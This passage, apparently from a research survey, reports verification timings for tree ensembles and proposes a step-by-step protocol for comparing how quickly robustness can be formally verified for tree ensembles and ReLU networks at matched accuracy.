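Raising the time limit from three minutes to ten did not increase the number of images decided. With a two-minute limit, Silva ran for 22,220 seconds in total, including about 20,160 seconds on the 168 images it never decided. The other images took about half a second each.

The specialised verifier checked every image on a large-spread forest in 129 seconds, or 0.03 seconds per image. In total time, this was about 170 times faster than verifying ordinary trees. Leaving out the undecided images shrinks the advantage to about 17 times, because ordinary trees did worst on them. The same omission could reverse the result of a comparison between trees and networks, so a study should report the share of undecided images alongside every verification time.

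### A protocol for a fair test

Most of the pieces for a fair comparison already exist. One way to combine them is as follows:

1. Choose the data. Gerlach and colleagues used tables on income, credit applications, card fraud and malware. All ten handwritten digits can serve as a fifth data set, where networks should have the advantage.
2. Train a range of models. For each data set, train at least six tree ensembles and six ReLU networks, from very small to as accurate as possible. Include forests and boosted trees, and repeat the training with several random seeds. Test large-spread ensembles and certified networks separately, since their training changes what is being compared.
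3. Match test accuracy to within one percentage point, on the same test rows. For fraud, where one class is rare, use a measure such as the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.
4. Choose shared epsilons. Gerlach and colleagues search for the epsilon at which attacks on an ordinary forest cost it about 10% of its accuracy. Do the same for a network, and test both families at both values and at one smaller value. An epsilon taken only from the forest might land where forests are hardest to verify.
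5. Choose the instances. Draw 200 test inputs at random from those that both models in a pair classify correctly, since a misclassified input needs no search. Use the same region for both, in the original units and with only valid categories.
6. Run the verifiers. Use Veritas, VoTE, Silva and a MILP solver for the trees, and α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck and nnenum for the networks. Allow 60 seconds per instance on machines of equal cost, and rerun the undecided instances with ten minutes.
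7. Report proofs, counterexamples and undecided instances separately, with the time for single queries and for the whole batch.

Applying the one-point margin requires a large test set. Gerlach and colleagues limited their larger tables to 10,000 rows and kept a fifth, or 2,000 rows, for testing. If exactly one of the two models is right on 5% of those test rows, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about half a point, so a one-point gap could be due to chance. With 10,000 test rows, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points.

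The comparison needs a manageable amount of computing time. Five data sets, two model families, six models per family, three values of epsilon and 200 inputs make 36,000 instances. With a limit of 60 seconds per instance, running one verifier per family on one round of trained models takes at most 600 hours. Half of the instances are for tree verifiers, which can run them in parallel on 32 cores and finish in about ten hours. Running all eight tools with several seeds would multiply these times, but many instances should finish long before the limit.

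The main result would be a plot for each data set and epsilon, with test accuracy on the horizontal axis and verification time on a logarithmic vertical axis. A curve for each family connects its fastest models at each level of accuracy, and a second panel shows the share of undecided instances. The vertical distance between the curves at a given accuracy is the speed advantage. If the curves cross, trees are faster up to some accuracy and slower beyond it. If one curve ends early, only the other family reaches the higher accuracies.

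As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Gerlach and colleagues use suitable tabular datasets, provide a way to choose epsilon and report timings for trees, but they don't include networks. VNN-COMP runs network verifiers on equal-cost machines with time limits, but it includes no tree ensembles and none of these datasets. Andriushchenko and Hein compared tree ensembles and networks on the same images, but did not compare verification times.
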